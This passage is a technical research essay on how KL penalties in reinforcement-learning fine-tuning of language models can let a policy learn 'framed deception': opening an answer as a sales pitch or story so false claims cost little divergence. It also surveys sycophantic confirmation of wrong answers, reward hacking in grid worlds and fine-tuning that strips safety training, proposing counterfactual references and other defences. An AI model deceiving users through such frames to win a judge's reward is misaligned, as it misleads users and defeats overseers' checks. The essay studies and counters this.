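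So a few tokens can change the outcome of a long answer, but the framing argument requires even fewer. If the opening frame determined the rest of the answer, swapping only the opening should have been enough to reproduce the trained model's advantage. That advantage depended on dozens of decisions, and matching the accuracy of the stronger of the two trained versions took about 280 of its tokens. A proof also differs from a sales pitch, because a good first line in a proof does not make every later step correct.

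The kind of token that changed fits the framing argument better. Where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time. Training mostly selected among continuations that were already plausible under the base model. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) suggests why short turning points may be easy to change. It treats an answer as long written stretches separated by brief decisions, such as whether to stop or try again. The immediate KL penalty on a written stretch grows with its length, but the penalty on a decision does not.

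### Which pipelines still have a KL penalty?

This matters for real systems only if their training includes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, and many recent pipelines have dropped that penalty. Practice has changed most for tasks where a program can check the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as typical for training on a learned reward model.

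In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert reports that reasoning models were often trained without the KL penalty so that they could learn faster. GLM-5's developers removed it for the same reason, and by his account the Kimi models from K2 to K3 had neither a penalty nor a reference model. His own team tried a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0). *Olmo 3* (2025) also leaves the penalty out and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result.

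Others keep the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general requests, with a KL term in the objective. Its developers found that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics may do better with a weak penalty or none. Smaller research projects also vary. In November 2026, *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) used a fixed β of 0.01, while the recipe in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had no penalty and no reference model.

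UK AISI lists Kimi among the developers that use a KL-style penalty, but Lambert, citing the developer's own report, says it does not. They may differ because UK AISI also counts token-level terms that it considers essentially the same. Many newer methods limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the latest training answers. This prevents sudden jumps, but without a fixed reference model, many small steps can still add up to a large departure from the original model. UK AISI says there is no public information on whether the leading closed models are trained with a KL penalty.

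Where a penalty remains, its strength decides whether a frame is worth having. In the supplement example, an advertisement with ten false claims requires 6.8 nats and an ordinary answer 30. At β = 0.01, even the ordinary answer loses only 0.3 points, so a judge that pays one extra point for the false claims would get them without any frame. At β = 0.05, the current default in open-instruct, a training library that Lambert describes, the ordinary answer loses 1.5 points and the advertisement 0.34. Only the advertisement is then worth the extra point. (Reward scales differ between projects, so a given β is not equally strict everywhere.)

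The form of the penalty also matters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Mind the Domain Gap* both put the penalty in the loss. DeepSeek's developers corrected their estimate so that it gives the right gradient for each token's own divergence, but the formula still omits how an opening changes the divergence of later tokens. A frame still has an indirect advantage because it changes what is likely under the reference model. After an advertising opening, false claims are already likely, so the penalty only weakly pulls the policy away from them.

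Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning may favor policies close to the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning matched the performance of supervised fine-tuning while diverging less from the starting model. They attribute this to the policy learning from its own answers, which means it can only reinforce what it already produces reasonably often. They also show that, in a simplified setting, such training converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that solve the task.

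In the supplement example, the closest policy that always makes ten false claims almost always writes advertisements. So a policy might favour framed deception even at β = 0, because it samples framed lies first. However, Shenfeld and colleagues did not test deception, and without a penalty, further training could spread the lies to ordinary answers.

### A direct test

None of these experiments lets a policy choose between deceiving in a plain answer and deceiving after a frame, which is the choice the framing argument is about. A direct test could ask a model about products, as Liang and colleagues did, with ten facts about each product in the prompt and a judge that sees only the answer. Each answer would need several claims, so that the KL penalty a frame saves on them can exceed the penalty for writing the frame. Bargaining is another possible setting. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies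 how honest language models are when they bargain with partial information, but the training losses it defines have no KL term, so an experimenter would need to add one.

The main step is to build two reference models that differ only in what follows an advertising opening. Both would open one answer in a hundred like an advertisement and be equally accurate in ordinary answers. In advertisements, one would make false claims and the other would be as accurate as usual. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one model, each on a different set of advertisements, then check the rates by sampling.

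For the supplement example, with one extra point of reward for ten false claims, the optimal policy would make all ten claims false in these shares of its answers:

| β | Reference with false advertisements | Reference with accurate advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 1 in a trillion |

With either reference, the penalty is too weak to prevent deception at β = 0.03 and strong enough to prevent it at β = 0.5, so the test is near β = 0.1. If the policy deceives about as often with both references there, its deception does not depend on false advertisements.

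Both policies should start from the same model, one that writes false advertisements, and only the reference in the penalty should differ. If each policy instead started as a copy of its reference, as is normal, the one with the dishonest reference would also sample more false advertisements. The researchers could not then tell whether it deceived more because the penalty for lying was smaller or because it found the lies sooner. The penalty should enter the reward as the log-ratio of the whole answer, which accounts for the effect of an opening on later tokens. A second set of runs with the more common token-by-token loss would show whether ignoring this effect discourages frames.

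After training, token swaps like those Meng and colleagues used could show where the deception starts. The researchers would take the first 20 tokens of the trained policy's answers and have the dishonest reference continue from there. If those tokens work as an advertising frame, about eight of the next ten claims should be false, even though the reference was never rewarded for lying. The researchers would also have the trained policy continue from the reference's ordinary openings. A policy that depends on the frame should go back to mostly true claims, while one that has learned to lie everywhere would keep lying.

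This check measures what the reference model does after an opening, whatever the opening looks like, so it could also detect a frame without an obvious label. Repeating it later in the answer and inside the reasoning would cover policies that put the frame in those places. If the reference model stays honest at every point until the first lie, as the UK AISI results suggest might happen, the policy incurs the KL penalty for the deception itself.

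The researchers would also need to ask the trained policy about the same facts plainly, to confirm that it can still state them correctly. They should then ask people who have read the complete answers what they believe about the product, because a frame that every reader sees through may lower the penalty without deceiving anyone.

Finally, the test needs more runs than the existing experiments had, and the researchers should set the rule for excluding runs before they start. They should keep runs in which the policy never finds the frame, because how often policies find it during training is part of the question.

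## Would another measure of divergence close the gap?

Framed deception adds little to the KL penalty because the reference model already deceives in some contexts. Developers could keep that reference and change how they measure the policy's distance from it. Some alternative measures heavily penalize the advertisement with ten false claims, but they penalize equally rare honest answers just as heavily. A few others make framing easier.

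### Total divergence or the average per token

A developer can limit the KL divergence of a whole answer or its average per token. In the supplement example, which has one claim every 40 tokens, false claims average 0.0056 nats per token in an advertisement and 0.075 in an ordinary answer. An average limit of 0.01 would rule out ordinary answers of any length in which every claim is false. It would also rule out the 400-token advertisement, because entering the frame raises the average to 0.017. But the policy enters the frame only once, so a longer advertisement spreads that divergence over more tokens. From about 1,040 tokens onward, every claim in an advertisement can be false and the average will still be within the limit.

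A limit on the total does not loosen with length. Eight nats leave room for 15 false claims in an advertisement and two in an ordinary answer, however long the text is. (If the reference's advertisements were either wholly false or wholly true, even this limit would not cap the number of lies, because continuing a wholly false advertisement would add almost nothing.)

The same problem affects penalties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that some systems divide the KL by the length of the answer. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends this because a penalty on the total can favour short answers and makes β harder to tune. But writing more then reduces the penalty for entering a frame. Suppose developers set the coefficient so that entering the advertisement takes 0.46 points off a 400-token answer, as it does at β = 0.1 without the division. It would then take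 only 0.23 points off an 800-token answer.

### Hard budgets

Even a penalty on the total fails if the reward is large enough to outweigh it. Cohen and colleagues gave their chat teacher a hard budget for this reason. At each token, their program mixes the reference's distribution with an altered one in the proportion that meets that token's target, then subtracts the drawn token's log-ratio from the budget. A higher reward can change how the policy uses the budget but cannot increase it.

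In the supplement example, only a tiny budget would make the false claims rare. Cohen and colleagues allowed budgets of 10 and 20 nats, and either would permit ten false claims in every answer. An average of one nat would still permit ten in 22 percent of answers, and limiting that to 1 percent would require a budget of 0.013 nats. With that budget, training could increase the share of answers containing an honest improvement from 1 percent to only 3 percent, or from 50 percent to 58 percent.

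How much a restraint limits learning depends on the task. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained models to translate and found that a KL penalty kept answers shorter without noticeably limiting translation quality. But that was an ordinary penalty, far looser than a budget of 0.013 nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises another concern about caps. If a judge sometimes overrates an answer enormously, a policy can get a very high average score by giving such answers rarely, which adds little KL. Once the policy reaches its cap, it can raise its score further by making those answers more extreme and giving up real quality elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues think the policy would then probably be no more useful than its reference model.

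The reward models tested did not seem to make errors this extreme. In a search for token sequences that one of them would score highly, the best was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of about 0.02 points. Making ten false claims in 1 percent of answers adds 0.013 nats in the supplement example, a thousand times less, so a KL penalty is much better at keeping out gibberish than fluent falsehoods.

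### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, where KL averages its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = E[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] − 1, with y drawn from π

Conditioning the reference on an event of probability p multiplies the probability of every answer in that event by 1/p. The KL divergence is then log(1/p), and the chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1. For ten false claims, the KL divergence is 6.8 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 930. If the reference wrote no advertisements and its errors were independent, the chi-squared divergence would be about ten trillion.

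How fast these numbers grow matters more than their size, since developers can rescale the coefficient. Suppose the judge gives one extra point for a kind of answer that the reference gives with probability p. Under a chi-squared penalty with coefficient λ, the optimal policy gives it with probability p + p(1 − p)/(2λ), or always if the formula exceeds one. The table compares the two penalties, both with a coefficient of 0.1.

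| Share of the reference's answers | Optimal share with KL | Optimal share with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 6% |
| 0.11% (ten false claims) | 96% | 0.6% |

A chi-squared penalty restricts rare improvements but allows common ones, so in this case it nearly stops the deception. But the last row would be the same for a correct diagnosis or an unusually clear explanation that the reference model produces once in 930 answers. Training is often meant to make good but rare answers common, and this penalty would largely prevent that.

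*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed chi-squared divergence for training on preferences, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes a mixture of chi-squared and KL as more robust than KL alone. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared chi-squared with KL on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained the model on the scores of a small reward model and judged the results with a larger one. Of the nine coefficients they tried for each measure, five produced a policy that scored better than the reference with chi-squared, and two did with KL. The best scores were close, at 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, against 16.37 for the reference. Even with the best KL coefficient, the policy exploited the reward model badly in one run out of five.

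This is decent evidence that chi-squared is easier to tune, but the typical failure in such training is nonsensical text, which is far less likely under the reference than an advertisement. The best chi-squared coefficient in this experiment was 0.0008. In the supplement example, the optimal policy at that strength would make ten false claims in 67 percent of its answers. (The reward scales differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

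The result also depends on whether developers apply chi-squared to whole answers, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, or add it up token by token. Both methods give the same total for KL, but not for chi-squared. Suppose the advertisement's opening takes 20 tokens and the reference would write each with probability 0.79, given the previous tokens. Each token then adds 0.26, so the opening adds about 5 in total, whereas the same change made at a single token would add 99. Each false claim adds 0.25 in the advertisement and 19 in an ordinary answer. Ten false claims add up to about 8 with the frame, including its opening, and 190 without it. The frame therefore reduces the penalty by a factor of about 25, compared with 4.4 for KL. A token-by-token version would favour policies that move gradually into a deceptive context.

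### Total variation distance

Total variation distance has the opposite problem. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to the same event. Moving 10 percent of a policy's probability to a new kind of answer adds at most 0.1 to the distance, even if the reference would never give that answer.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if a policy maximises reward under a cap on total variation distance, every action it takes more often than the reference does maximises expected reward. If the policy had raised the probability of a worse action, it could shift a little of that excess to a better one. The shift would add no more distance at the better action than it removed at the worse one, so the policy would stay within the cap and earn more reward, which means it could not already have been optimal.

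The result holds even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. Under a total variation cap of 0.1, a policy could give the falsehood the judge scores highest in 10 percent of answers even if the reference never gives it, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. Total variation removes the advantage of framing, but only because a plain lie then adds as little divergence as a framed one.

### Actions and the states they lead to

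A KL penalty usually compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose instead comparing the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there.

One of their tests uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets the insulin doses. The training reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health. A policy can give slightly smaller doses than the reference, so that its actions look similar, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects this drift directly. The table shows median health scores over five runs (in thousands, higher is better), with the best coefficient for each penalty.

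| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Reference | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Here the choice between actions and states mattered much more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising chi-squared occupancy divergence gives a lower bound on the change in true reward, if the training reward correlates with the true reward on the reference's behaviour. They show that no penalty of this general type can give such a guarantee if it applies only to actions.

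The advantage disappears for a single written answer. Many sequences of insulin doses can lead to the same glucose level, but only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text. If the state is everything written so far, each state already contains its whole history. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL between occupancy measures then equals the sum of the token-level KLs, which without discounting is the sequence KL that developers already use. (Their action penalty for the simulators is scaled to be an average over steps, so part of the contrast in the glucose test may resemble the difference between an average and a total.)

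They expect the two approaches to give different results for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. For example, a sales agent could lead customers to the same belief through many different conversations. If developers could measure how often customers end up with that belief, they could apply a penalty to that frequency.

### Coarser descriptions of an answer

Developers could apply the same idea to text by describing answers more coarsely. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) groups all outputs that carry out the same action and adds up their probabilities. By the chain rule, the sequence KL equals the KL between the grouped distributions plus a nonnegative remainder, so grouping answers cannot raise the KL. This is the data-processing inequality, which also holds for chi-squared and total variation.

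If a program records only whether an answer opens like an advertisement, a policy that always opens that way has a KL of 4.6 nats, whatever it says afterwards. If the program instead records whether all ten claims are false, a policy that always deceives has a KL of 6.8 nats. This is no more than the minimum KL for always deceiving under the full description, so switching to the coarser description cannot by itself increase the KL penalty for deception.

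However, this measure can let developers use a stronger penalty. A policy that changes its style or reasoning without making ten false claims more often has no divergence under this description, so developers could raise the coefficient without discouraging those changes. At a coefficient of 1, the optimal policy would make ten false claims in 0.3 percent of its answers, even if the judge gave an extra point for them. But the measure requires a program that recognises false claims, and developers who had a reliable one could use it to correct the judge. If the program missed certain falsehoods, training would favour those.

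### When no penalty strength works

A penalty has to allow the improvements developers want and block the behaviour they don't want. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether a penalty of any strength could do both in four small grid worlds. In one, a switch makes pushing rocks earn more training reward than collecting diamonds, although collecting diamonds is still the real goal.

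For each world, they compared a reference policy, which was safe and had stopped learning, with a policy that exploited the training reward and a policy trained on the true reward. They then checked whether a penalty on occupancy divergence, at any strength, would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. The table gives the percentage of ten random seeds for which such a strength existed. Softmax and ε-greedy are two ways of turning the learned action values into probabilities.

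| Probabilities and measure | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen cases, no penalty strength worked for any seed. Laidlaw and colleagues had much better results in a tomato-watering world, where chi-squared occupancy regularisation raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. But they trained their reference on the true reward and then added 10 percent random actions, so it was already close to the desired behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues trained their reference in a version of each world without the exploit, and its behaviour carried over imperfectly. Their check also ranks only three finished policies, so it gives little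 evidence of what training with the penalty would find.

The supplement example shows how a frame can cause the same problem. Suppose the judge gives half a point for an honest improvement that appears in 1 percent of the reference's answers, and one point for ten false claims. Always making the honest improvement adds 4.6 nats of divergence. It beats the reference only if β is below about 0.11, and it beats the deception, at 6.8 nats, only if β is above 0.22, so no β satisfies both conditions. Without advertisements in the reference, the deception would take 30 nats, and any β between 0.02 and 0.11 would work.

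A chi-squared penalty solves this case. The honest improvement has a divergence of 99 and the deception 930, so any λ between about 0.0006 and 0.005 ranks the honest policy first. But if the honest improvement were at least as rare as the deception, neither penalty would work at any strength, because the deception gets a higher score from the judge and its penalty would be no larger.

### Probability carries no information about honesty

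KL, chi-squared and total variation are all f-divergences, which average some function f of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities, here over the reference's answers. For the reference conditioned on an event of probability p, any f-divergence equals

p · f(1/p) + (1 − p) · f(0)

The formula depends on how likely the event is, but not on whether the answers in it are honest. The choice of f therefore affects only how quickly the penalty grows as the event becomes rarer. A steeper measure can help when the reference model deceives less often than it shows the good behavior developers want to reinforce.

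That condition is hardest to meet in contexts where the reference deceives routinely. In the supplement example, the reference makes all ten claims false in 11 percent of the advertisements that users request. The chi-squared divergence for always doing so is about 8, compared with 930 for the plain question. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy would make every claim false in 59 percent of requested advertisements, compared with 0.6 percent of answers to the plain question.

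## Can the penalty be made to depend on the context?

A penalty based only on probabilities cannot penalize a false sales pitch more than an equally improbable honest answer. A penalty that also depended on the context could, where context means the kind of text the policy is writing and whether the user asked for it. Developers could vary the KL coefficient with the context, subtract reward when the policy enters a frame nobody requested, or remove the frame from the reference model's input when it scores the text that follows.

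### A coefficient that varies

With a varying coefficient, training would maximise

E[r(x, y)] − E[ Σₜ β(cₜ) · KLₜ ]

Here KLₜ is the divergence at token position t, and cₜ is a label, such as "fiction" or "factual answer", that a classifier assigns to the prompt and the answer so far. In the supplement example, suppose β is 0.1 in ordinary text and 0.5 inside an advertisement. The penalty is then 0.46 points for the opening and 1.1 points for the ten false claims. The total of about 1.6 points exceeds the one point the judge gives for the claims. With β at 0.1 throughout, the total would be only 0.68.

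Developers already vary the KL coefficient, β, though not to protect honesty. The controllers Lambert describes adjust β to reach a target divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did, so they respond to the progress of training and not to context. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a screen, multiplies β by the answer's reward divided by the maximum reward. This gave a 1.8 percent gain over the best fixed coefficient.

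The closest case is *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which varies the strength of the KL penalty by domain, but its developers cite performance as the reason, and their published objective has a single β. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives another reason for such differences. The researchers set β to zero when a program can compare answers with the truth, because there is no learned judge to exploit. When there are no correct answers to compare against, they set β to 0.05, because a model rewarded only for consistency could settle on answers that are consistently wrong. This rule makes the penalty strongest where the judge is easiest to fool, which is probably also where deception gains the most reward.

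### A surcharge for unrequested frames

A surcharge leaves β alone and subtracts s points whenever the answer contains a frame that the user did not request:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) − s · P(unrequested frame)

The probability in the last term is the policy's. The surcharge effectively lowers the reward, so the earlier formula for the optimal policy still applies, and the surcharge has the same effect as adding s/β nats to the entry cost. At β = 0.1, a surcharge of half a point adds 5 nats and reduces the share of answers with ten false claims from 96 to 14 percent. A surcharge of one point cancels the judge's extra point and returns the share to the reference's rate, about 0.1 percent.

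The extra penalty applies to both true and false advertisements. At one point, it makes every unrequested advertisement 22,000 times less likely relative to ordinary answers.

### A reference that does not see the frame

The most direct remedy changes what the reference model reads. After the policy has written its frame, the reference scores each later token as if the frame were absent:

E[ Σₜ log( π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ|x, cut(y₁…yₜ₋₁)) ) ]

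The function "cut" deletes a completed frame from the answer so far and keeps everything else. The reference model reads this shortened text, while the policy still reads its own full text. The result is a counterfactual reference, which estimates what the reference would have written next if the policy had not set up the frame.

In the supplement example, the opening still adds 4.6 nats. Each false claim now adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, as it would in an ordinary answer. The total for ten false claims rises from 6.8 to about 35 nats. True claims inside an advertisement now add less to the penalty, because the reference no longer expects claims there to be false.

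| Answer | Nats with the usual reference | Nats with the counterfactual reference |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, ten false claims | 6.8 | 34.6 |
| Advertisement, ten true claims | 20.7 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary answer, ten false claims | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary answer, ten true claims | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This reversal is the main advantage of the counterfactual reference. Once a policy has started an advertisement, the usual penalty pulls it towards the false claims that normally follow, while the counterfactual penalty pulls it back towards true claims.

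Because the cut depends only on the text so far, the reference's scores still multiply into a proper probability distribution over answers. The new penalty is an ordinary KL divergence from that distribution, so the formula for the optimal policy holds. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would make ten false claims in about two of every billion answers. (If the classifier needed the complete answer before it could decide what to cut, the scores might not form a distribution, and this result would not follow.)

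Research on on-policy distillation suggests why the reference model's context matters. In this method, a student model writes answers and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model, usually with the same reverse KL. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the student therefore determines where the teacher's supervision applies. In *Correcting or Continuing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on 904 competition problems that it often failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the KL divergence from the teacher kept falling during training. The same pipeline raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6 to 48.2 percent.

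Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher given a wrong step predicts how the mistaken solution continues, so matching the teacher can reinforce the error. Similarly, a teacher given a sales opening could predict a dishonest continuation, and matching it could reinforce the dishonesty. Their evidence is indirect. The main test had only 30 problems. Training directly on correct solutions also lowered accuracy, so the teacher's exposure to errors is unlikely to be the only cause of the drop.

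Scoring the same tokens under two contexts is technically routine. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) penalises a student for diverging from a teacher that reads a guiding text the student does not see. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) inserts a harmful context before the teacher's copy of an answer, keeps the answer's tokens identical, and measures the divergence at each position. The counterfactual reference would delete text instead of adding it.

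### Text with a hole in it

Deleting text can leave later sentences that refer to things no longer in the context, a problem that adding text mostly avoids. If the policy opens with a story about a woman named Rosa, cutting the opening might leave a reply that begins with "she also noticed" or with the second half of a comparison. Such text was rare in the reference model's training data, so the model's probabilities there are a weaker guide to whether a claim is believable.

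The penalty would then apply to style and coherence as well as to false claims. Suppose the missing opening makes each of the other 380 tokens in an advertisement 0.05 nats less likely on average. That adds 19 nats, or 1.9 points at β = 0.1, even if every claim is true.

Developers could replace the frame with a neutral opening instead of leaving a gap, and average over several such openings so that no single one matters much. They could also use the counterfactual score only for tokens that carry a factual claim, and the usual score for the rest. In "this capsule contains no caffeine", for example, the important choice is between "no" and a word that makes the sentence false. This would reduce the penalty on style, but it requires a program that can find factual claims, and that program would also make mistakes.

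### Who decides that a text is fiction?

A context-conditional penalty can backfire if the policy controls the context. Suppose developers set β to 0.01 for fiction, because invention is its purpose, and to 0.1 for everything else, and a classifier labels the context based on the answer so far. The policy can then reduce its penalty on any text by first declaring it a story.

This works even if the reference's stories are as accurate as its ordinary answers. Suppose the reference opens 1 percent of its answers as stories, and only 5 percent of the claims in them are false. With β at 0.1 throughout, a story with ten false claims would lose 3.5 points, compared with 3.0 for an ordinary answer with the same claims. With the lighter coefficient inside stories, the model would lose 0.46 points for the opening and 0.30 for the false claims, or 0.76 in total. If the judge gives one point for the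 claims, the developers' lighter coefficient has made it worthwhile for the model to deceive inside a story, which it would not have been under the reference and a uniform penalty.

The label therefore has to come from the user's request, before the policy writes anything. The coefficient is then β(x) instead of β(cₜ), and the policy can't change it by choosing a different opening. Developers already choose references this way when they combine several specialised teachers into one model. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the domain of the prompt determines which teacher supplies the target probabilities. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the choice as a function of the query alone. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), pipelines for models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also combine teachers, and most implementations select them with domain labels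 on the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its objective as a weighted sum of the divergences from its experts.

These systems are designed to combine skills, not to prevent deception. They also solve only part of the problem, because the chosen teacher's predictions still depend on everything the student has written. If a prompt about a supplement selected a "factual" reference that became dishonest after a sales opening, the policy could write that opening and then make false claims with little KL penalty.

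In a long conversation, a policy can also prompt the user to change the context. It can offer to write a customer testimonial, and if the user says yes, the request comes from the user even though the policy suggested it. It would be safer to ignore requests that only accept the policy's suggestion, or to determine the context from the user's first message, though this would misread users who really do change their minds.

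### Three requests

Suppose the request fixes the context, and the counterfactual reference removes only frames that the policy adds. The table applies this rule to three requests about the supplement, assuming that claims in stories and pitches are false 80 percent of the time under the reference.

| Request and answer | Who could be deceived | Usual nats for ten false claims | Nats with unrequested frames cut |
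|---|---|---|---|
| Story requested, story written | Later readers who do not know it is a story | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Sales pitch requested, pitch written | Customers who read the pitch | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Factual question, pitch written | The user | 6.8 | 34.6 |

The rule works well for both the story and the factual question. The policy can write fiction for a user who wants it without an extra penalty, but it gains little from using a pitch to answer a user who wants facts.

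It does not help with a requested pitch, because the frame is in the prompt and there is nothing to cut, and the customers have not seen the request. Developers could raise the coefficient for such requests, but that would only hold the policy closer to a reference that makes all ten claims false in 11 percent of its pitches. At β = 2, the optimal policy would still make all ten false in 17 percent of its pitches.

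A better option is to treat fiction and persuasion differently. For a sales pitch, the reference could score factual claims as if the user had asked a plain question, which would raise the total penalty for ten false claims from 2.2 to 30 nats. For a story, the reference would still be given the original request, because the same treatment would penalise nearly every invented sentence. A pitch could still be enthusiastic and choose which facts to mention, but this penalty would not stop it from misleading customers with true statements.

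### Heavier penalties on certain tokens

Most existing experiments with selective penalties concern refusals rather than deception. They resemble the designs above because they tie a model to its reference more closely in some places than in others.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models with a constraint that kept them close to their original probabilities, and they set its strength separately for each token position. The strength was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 after that, with larger values holding the model closer. They tried to remove the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to only 4.6 percent.

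Varying the constraint's strength by position mattered. With a strength of 0.1 at every position, 86.2 percent of answers were harmful. A strength of 2 at every position kept this to 0.5 percent but limited what the model could learn from harmless data. Fine-tuned on such data, it improved on two tasks, though less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 25.5 to 2.1 percent. On the same problems, the model with the early constraint scored 37.4 percent and one with ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.7 percent. Part of the early constraint's protection came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this, 29.1 percent of answers were harmful.

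In reward training, a heavy penalty on early tokens would discourage a sales opening, but it would also discourage every other change of opening. A policy could also write one ordinary sentence and start its pitch after the heavily penalised tokens.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, applied the penalty to selected vocabulary items instead of selected positions. They compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its base version on harmful prompts and picked the 50 tokens whose probabilities safety training had raised most, including "cannot" and "but". During later fine-tuning, they penalised changes in the relative probabilities of these tokens. They also had the reference model score each position a second time from only the answer so far, without the user's prompt, and mixed the two sets of scores.

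They tested the parts by adding them one at a time while fine-tuning on news classification, with 10 percent harmful data. The table gives the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and accuracy on the news task.

| Penalty | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Restricted to 50 safety tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Weighted by each token's importance | 51.5% | 89.2% |
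| Reference also scores without the prompt | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Second score fades later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

The largest improvement came from changing the reference model's input, not from choosing which tokens to penalise. That is encouraging for the counterfactual reference, although Wang and colleagues removed only the prompt, whereas a counterfactual reference keeps the prompt and removes part of the answer.

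They also retested the constraint on early tokens, and it worked less well than Qi and colleagues had reported. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with 10 percent harmful data, the constrained model gave harmful answers to 80 percent of the HarmBench prompts and solved 56 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 94.5 and 82 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and data, but the result suggests that protecting a fixed set of positions is fragile.

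Token weighting probably transfers poorly from refusals to deception. Refusals share a small vocabulary, but a lie about a supplement can use the same words, such as "contains" or "cures", as a true statement about another product.

### A penalty on chosen examples

Another approach applies the KL penalty only to a selected set of prompts and answers. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. They compared seven ways of using about 300 examples of good behaviour to prevent this wider change while still letting the model learn the medical behaviour. A KL penalty on those examples was one of the two best methods. Adding the examples to the training data did not help.

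Their other experiment is closer to deception. They trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using data in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm users' wrong answers. The researchers counted these confirmations only when the model gave the correct answer to a plain question, so many of them fit the definition of deception used here. A KL penalty on examples in which the assistant corrected the user about capital cities was one promising remedy, though the results varied widely across six training runs.

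The protection was strongest near the chosen examples. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors. A KL penalty computed on honest answers to plain questions might therefore do little inside a sales pitch. The policy cannot change where the penalty applies, because developers choose the examples, but developers would have to anticipate the contexts where it might deceive. Adding the reference model's own advertisements to the examples would not help, because the penalty would then preserve their false claims.

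### Generating under one prompt and training under another

Of the methods tested so far, recontextualization addresses deception most directly. It changes the prompt after the model writes an answer and before the model trains on it. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), the model answers a prompt, sometimes with an added instruction to be honest, and the judge scores the answer as usual. The training update then treats the answer as a response to a more permissive prompt, such as one that ends with an instruction to lie to the user.

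If the answer was a lie, training reinforces lying on request, and if it was honest, training reinforces honesty despite an instruction to lie. Either way, the judge's mistakes should do less to make the model lie when nobody has asked it to.

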